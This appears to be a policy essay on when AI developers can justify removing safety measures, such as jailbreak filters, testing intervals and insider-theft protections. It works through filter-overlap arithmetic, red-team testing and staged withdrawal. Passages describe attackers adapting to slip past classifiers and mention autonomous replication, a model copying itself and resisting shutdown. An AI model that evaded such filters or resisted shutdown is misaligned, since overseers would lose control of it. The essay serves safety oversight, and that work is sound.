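| Purpose | What harm was the measure meant to prevent, and who or what would cause it? | Partial. Anthropic's Risk Reports must describe threats and current mitigations, but not the purpose of a measure that Anthropic drops |
| Evidence | What shows that the measure fails, or that nobody needs it? | Partial. California, New York (from 2027) and the EU code require reasons, but not published data |
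| Unique contribution | What does it stop that the other measures miss? | None |
| Replacement | What takes over its job? | Partial. Anthropic promises equal or better protection against chemical and biological weapons, and the EU code requires equivalents for its listed security controls |
| Return | What would make the developer restore it? | None, beyond general duties to review a framework |
| Approval | Who agreed, and could anyone have refused? | Yes, but only inside the company |
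| Publication | Can outsiders find the change and the reason for it? | Partial. The laws require reasons but no complete list of changes |

### Working through the checks

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. They can help with the first check because a developer that has written one can look up which claims a measure supports. In its August Risk Report, for example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and separately that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misbehaviour. Removing a sandbox, which confines a model to a closed environment, would undermine the claim about safeguards but not the one about covert abilities.

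The same measure can appear in more than one document, so someone checking a deletion from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* should also look at the company's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Some reasons for removing a measure are worse than others. Anthropic says it will try not to lower the goals in its Roadmap "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is a good rule but hard to apply, since failing to reach a goal is also some evidence that the goal was unrealistic. OpenAI's rule of tracking only measurable risks makes sense for deciding what to test, but a danger nobody can measure may be just as large as a measurable one.

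OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second list, of risks that it studies but does not track. In 2025 it moved autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, onto this list. The framework gives "Convert Autonomous Replication and Adaptation to a Tracked Category" as the potential response, so OpenAI could track the risk again, but the framework doesn't specify what finding would lead it to do so.

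The level of approval a removal needs should depend on the reason for it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A Risk Report normally needs approval only from the two executives, but the board and the Trust must also approve it if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already create. This is a sensible precaution, because executives have the most to gain from that argument. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The reviewers could confirm that the board approved a removal, but they don't assess whether the removal was safe.

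A developer could adapt a tougher procedure from OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, although those guidelines cover training and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, that a second person looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Each senior reviewer can then veto the training run. For removals, the written dissent would be useful and take little effort. The veto is riskier, because one reviewer who feared blame could keep a useless measure in place indefinitely.

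Readers can miss a removal even when the developer publishes every change. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the main version history on Anthropic's website did not flag the removal of the company's promise to define ASL-4 in advance. A redline linked from the same page did show it. The timing of publication also matters. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a 2024 promise to update the public policy "before any changes take effect", whereas the current version allows Anthropic to publish changes on the day they take effect.

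### Three filters

The check that developers are most likely to get wrong is the one on unique contribution. Suppose a developer has three filters, and people make 10,000 harmful attempts to get past them. Tested alone, filter A stops 90% of the attempts, B stops 80% and C stops 5%. If the filters fail independently, the number that get through all three is

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 190

Filter C looks like a waste of money. If the developer drops it and spends the savings on raising B to 85%, the number becomes

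10,000 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 150

So removing C, and using its budget well, makes the system safer.

But the filters may not fail independently. A and B together miss 200 attempts. C stops 500 of the 10,000, and those 500 could include all of the 200 or none. Suppose C detects a trick that the other two often miss, and stops 80 of the 200, or 40%. Then 120 attempts get through while C is in place. Dropping C to improve B would let 150 through, 30 more.

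Let c be the share of attempts missed by A and B that C stops, b the share of attempts that B stops now, and b′ the share it would stop after the improvement. Dropping C helps only if

c < (b′ − b) / (1 − b)

Here the threshold is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%, so the developer should keep C if it stops more than 25% of what the others miss. The formula doesn't use the 5% that C stops when tested alone.

The improvement to B needs the same scrutiny. If the extra attempts it stops are all ones that A already stops, 200 attempts get through after the removal, compared with 190 before, leaving the developer slightly less safe despite the better filter.

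### Testing a removal before making it

The developer can measure c in a test by sending the same attacks through the system with and without C. Or it can have every filter score every attack, including those another filter has already blocked. If blocked attacks skip the remaining filters, C never scores most of the attacks, and the developer can't tell where the filters overlap.

The precision of the result depends on how many attacks A and B miss. With 200 misses and a true share of 25%, the estimate will usually be within 6 percentage points. With 20 misses, it could easily be off by 19 points, too imprecise to decide a case near the break-even point. Good filters make this problem worse because they miss few attacks. Anthropic's testers found one serious failure in 198,000 queries to its newest classifier system. At that rate, collecting 200 failures would take about 40 million queries.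 A developer could get more failures by weakening the other filters, but it would then be testing a different system.

Replaying old attacks also misses how attackers would adapt. Suppose C stops only 20 of the 200 attempts that get past A and B, or 10%, which is well below the break-even. But all 20 use the same trick, which neither A nor the improved B can detect. On the old attacks, dropping C still looks right, since 155 attempts get through instead of 180. Then other attackers learn that the trick works, and 500 of the next 10,000 attempts use it. About 630 now get through, compared with about 170 if the developer had kept C and left B alone. To find this out in advance, the developer should tell its testers that C is gone and give them time to look for new attacks.

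A second method is to run the old and new safeguards side by side on real requests, with only one making the decisions. Anthropic did this for a month with its newest classifiers. The method is very good for counting harmless requests that a filter would refuse, and staff can examine the cases where the two systems disagree. But they won't notice attacks that both systems miss, and a month of traffic may contain no serious attack. Real attackers also respond only to the system that is blocking them, so the comparison can't show what they would try against the other one.

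A side-by-side comparison can also measure the wrong thing. When Anthropic compared its automated red-teaming with its bug bounties, its test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties. This is a fair test of the new system, but passing it would not justify ending the bounties, which Anthropic's policy still includes. The automated system could find more jailbreaks overall and still miss the few that only people find, so Anthropic would need to count those separately.

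The developer can also withdraw a safeguard in stages. It might switch off a filter for a random 1% of users, compare them with everyone else, and continue only if the results stay below a limit it set beforehand. This tests the removal under real conditions and is easy to reverse. However, a trial without failures is only weak evidence that rare failures won't happen later. If no failures occur in n requests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300,000 requests without a serious failure, the rate could still be one in 100,000, which would mean 10,000 failures in a billion requests.

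A trial that removes a filter from 1% of accounts may end before attackers notice it. If they do notice, they can look for an unfiltered account, and someone with 100 accounts would have a 63% chance of holding at least one. With a filter against biological weapons, the trial would also expose the public to the harm the filter is meant to prevent. Staged withdrawal is therefore better suited to measures whose failure the developer can notice and repair. For other measures, tests with hired attackers are safer, although they may behave differently from real ones.

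### Anthropic's testing interval

In 2024, Anthropic extended its three-month testing interval to as much as six months. The shorter interval was fairly clearly meant to limit how long a newly dangerous model could go unnoticed, since a model can gain abilities after its main training, for example through fine-tuning. Anthropic kept its other trigger for testing, a fourfold increase in effective computing power, so the change mainly affected the detection of abilities gained after main training.

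Anthropic's reason, that frequent rounds crowded out more thorough ones, is plausible, but the changelog gives no hours, costs or examples.

Whether the old interval caught anything that the new one misses depends on how good the tests are. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a random time, rounds of testing are T months apart, and each round has a chance d of detecting the danger. The average delay before anyone detects it is

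delay = T/d − T/2

If the three-monthly tests detect the danger half the time, the average delay is 4.5 months. The six-monthly tests must detect it at least 80% of the time to match that. If the three-monthly tests detect it more than two-thirds of the time, even perfect six-monthly tests are slower on average. The formula assumes that each round has an independent chance of detecting the danger. If a test misses a danger because of a flaw in its design, repeating it sooner won't help, and Anthropic's case for spending the time on better tests is stronger.

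Nobody outside Anthropic knows these detection rates. The company could estimate them by running the old and new tests on models that it later judged to have crossed a threshold, and counting how many each set of tests would have caught. It could also publish how much staff time the longer interval saved and which improvements resulted.

Anthropic didn't say what would make it return to a three-month interval. Faster progress would be an obvious reason. If its models are now improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated in November 2026, six months brings as much change as a year used to. The current policy partly addresses this by tying some of the work to events. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.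 This is better than waiting for a date, but it works only if Anthropic notices the risk.

The change largely passes the approval and publication checks, since Anthropic disclosed both the change and its reason. It was probably reasonable in 2024, but Anthropic hasn't shown that the better tests made up for the longer wait.

### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

The case for dropping sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 is weaker because nothing replaced the measure. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the standard is meant to make models harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to protect model weights from theft. The edit removed the part of the theft protection that covered employees with access to systems that process the weights, who are among the people best placed to steal them.

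Anthropic cited no evidence that protection against insiders had failed. It argued that few employees could steal a model, but readers can't judge that argument without knowing how many have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee with access has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the model in a given year. With 100 such employees, the chance of a leak is about 1% a year, but with 1,000 it is almost 10%.

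It is also unknown how much insider protection adds to other controls. Some of those, such as the limit on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, might stop a dishonest employee as well as an outside hacker. Anthropic could test this by asking trusted employees to attempt a mock theft, with and without the controls designed for insiders. A failed attempt would be some evidence that the controls in place stop the methods those employees tried, but Anthropic would learn little from it about how often a real employee might want to steal a model.

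The strongest reason to reconsider the exclusion is that Anthropic's models have changed. In 2025, Anthropic largely set theft aside as a danger from AI that automates research, but its current policy covers more capable systems and recommends much more protection. It says a developer that reaches the threshold for automated AI research should be able to argue that "even malicious employees" with the highest levels of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe much more easily. According to the policy, this will probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Zinner reported that Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had reached this threshold.

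But this is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other companies don't. It does plan to have AI search its development logs for suspicious behaviour, including by employees. This could restore some of the protection, although the search may find a theft only after it has happened.

The change was easy to find, and the changelog gave reasons for it. But Anthropic called it a "minor revision" to a footnote on its policy page, and made it about a week before activating ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic hasn't published how many employees the exclusion covered, whether it relaxed any actual controls, or whether the company could have met the old standard when it activated ASL-3. Based on what is public, the exclusion is defensible for the biological threat in 2025, but Anthropic needs a new argument for models past the research threshold.

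### Only stricter, or removable with proof?

A simple way to avoid these disputes would be a one-way rule, under which a developer can tighten its commitments but never loosen them. Outsiders could check compliance by comparing the old and new texts, and a company under commercial pressure couldn't justify an exception to itself. Firm requirements may also produce better safeguards. If Anthropic could have dropped its ASL-3 standard as soon as it became difficult to meet, it might not have built the classifiers that *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits to that standard.

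Anthropic's promise to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, which GovAI counts among the company's unilateral commitments, is already something like a one-way rule. A one-way rule for every commitment would be much harder to defend. Anthropic would still be promising a sixfold buffer that it can't measure, and developers would learn to promise less because they could never correct a mistake. It also isn't always clear what counts as stricter. A rule against removing any filter would forbid the developer in the example from dropping C even when this cuts successful attacks from 190 to 150, while a rule against lowering overall protection would allow it.

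One approach is to allow a removal if the developer can prove that it's safe. No test can rule out a rare disaster, however, so the standard of proof could depend on the stakes. Suppose dropping a filter saves $5 million a year but, if the filter is useful, adds a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $100 million a year, so the removal is worthwhile only if the chance that the filter is useful is below 5%. If the worst result were instead $10 million of repairable damage a year, the developer could drop the filter even with a 50% chance that it's useful.

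Removing a duplicate form or an outdated meeting should require only a short explanation, but removing a barrier against biological weapons should require attack tests, a replacement and a reviewer from outside the company. The outside reviewer matters because the developer holds the evidence and saves money if the measure is removed. Anthropic let METR examine confidential data on the pace of its research, so a similar arrangement should be possible for removals.

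Some commitments, such as a promise to pause or to let outsiders test a model, have no failure rate to measure. For these, a developer could announce a planned removal some weeks ahead, so that people who relied on the promise can object while the decision is still open.

It is probably best to apply a one-way rule to the overall level of protection against catastrophic harm, and to let developers remove the individual measures that provide it if they have proof. Restoring a measure should need much less proof than removing one, because a developer that restores a filter by mistake loses some money and annoys some users until it switches the filter off again.
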